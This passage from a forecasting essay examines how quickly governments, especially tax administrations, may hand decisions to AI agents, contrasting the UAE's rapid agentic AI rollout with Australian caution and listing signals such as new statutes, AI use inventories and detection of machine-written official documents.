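The clearest sign of rivalry comes from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which announced in April 2026 that it would move 50% of its government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. In Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, describes agents for "autonomous execution and decision-making" and promises that the UAE will be the first government to deploy them at scale. The government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the agents.

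That is a strong incentive, and it rewards speed over care. But the 50% is not a share of decisions. If a government has 1,000 services and agents handle renewals and enquiries for 500 of them, it can declare the target met without having delegated any decisions about fines.

The details so far concern services. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, from May, lists four categories for the first phase: services for citizens, services for residents, services for businesses, and general public services. None is enforcement, although a business service could include a tax refund. The government also plans to train 80,000 federal employees.

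In late November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and FedAI, a shared platform that gives government bodies access to AI models and tools. Gokulan reports in *UAE's next AI leap* that 17 partners have joined the platform, and that the strategy aims to at least halve the time government operations take and to improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%. The accuracy target is ambiguous. It might mean cutting an error rate from 10% to 1%, but without a published starting point, outsiders can't tell whether the government has met it.

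Dubai's own programme will assess, but not necessarily deploy, hundreds of possible uses of agents across 33 government entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026).

Australian officials are in much less of a hurry. In Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026), the tax office's chief information officer, Mark Sawade, expects people's own agents to file their returns eventually, but says that government services are "a long way" from dealing with such agents. There is still no settled way to prove whom an agent acts for or to decide who is liable for its mistakes. Jonathon Thorpe of Services Australia thinks agents are easier to use inside an agency, and would have them support staff rather than deal with the public. Services Australia ran Robodebt, which may explain some of the caution.

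The UAE's deadline falls around April 2028. If the UAE succeeds with agents in tax or customs enforcement, it adds only one country to a count that must reach 29, but it also gives other countries an example to copy. Australia's position is probably more typical of the countries in the OECD comparison, and it supports a middle value for deployment closer to 5% a year than 20%.

### Signals to watch

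*New statutes* affect the legal step, and a forecaster can often see them coming a year or more ahead. The ones to look for let software decide *against* people, since many laws already let it approve things. Australia's planned framework for automated decisions and British regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement would both be informative. If new laws raised legal permission from 50% to 80%, the tax estimate would rise from four administrations to six, so a few statutes should move a forecast only slightly. Many statutes passed close together would matter more, because they would also show that governments wanted to use the power.

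*National AI inventories* show only the uses that agencies disclose. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) cites a news report that American agencies disclosed more than 3,000 uses in 2025. But defence and intelligence bodies are exempt, and auditors have found some inventories incomplete or inaccurate. Even an accurate total would be a poor signal. A better one is a change in the description of a single system, for instance from "helps staff select returns" to "selects returns". Comparing each year's entry with the last takes an afternoon and could catch the change before any survey does.

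Atkinson and O'Bryan propose looking for traces of AI writing in official documents, a signal that does not depend on what governments disclose. They ran a commercial detector over more than 3,000 documents from ten American and Chinese sources. In 2021 it flagged almost none of the text as machine-written. By spring 2026 four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing, and the detector flagged on average 7% of the text in the Chinese sources and 5% in the American ones. It flagged 13% of the text from China's internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules on AI. It found no signs of AI writing in documents from the White House science office or in AI-related documents in the Federal Register, where American agencies publish their rules.

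The method detects machine drafting, which doesn't show who made the decision. A civil servant who uses a chatbot to polish a press release has delegated no discretion. Detectors also make mistakes, work unevenly across languages and can fail when someone edits the text. The method would be more useful to forecasters if applied to published tax decisions or to refusal letters that claimants share. A sudden rise in machine-written reasons for refusing refunds would be good evidence that level 2 had arrived, whatever the authority said. If the reasons also became more alike from case to case, reviewers would probably be signing drafts without changing them.

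The next full ISORA survey, expected in 2028, could settle much of this if it added one question: whether an AI system opens audits or imposes penalties before an official has reviewed the file, and in what share of cases. Without the share, the answers would have the same weakness as the adoption rate.

The deployment rate is the first number to revise, whatever questions the survey includes. On the middle values, about 22 administrations could start deployment, which gives about 44 chances over 2027 and 2028. If none is known to have started by the end of 2028, the rule of thumb puts the yearly rate below 7%, and the high value of 20% should be dropped. If five have started, the rate is about 11% a year, and the estimate for 2030 rises from four administrations to about seven. Ten or more would point to a rate above 20%, and the 2% chance of reaching half would be much too low.
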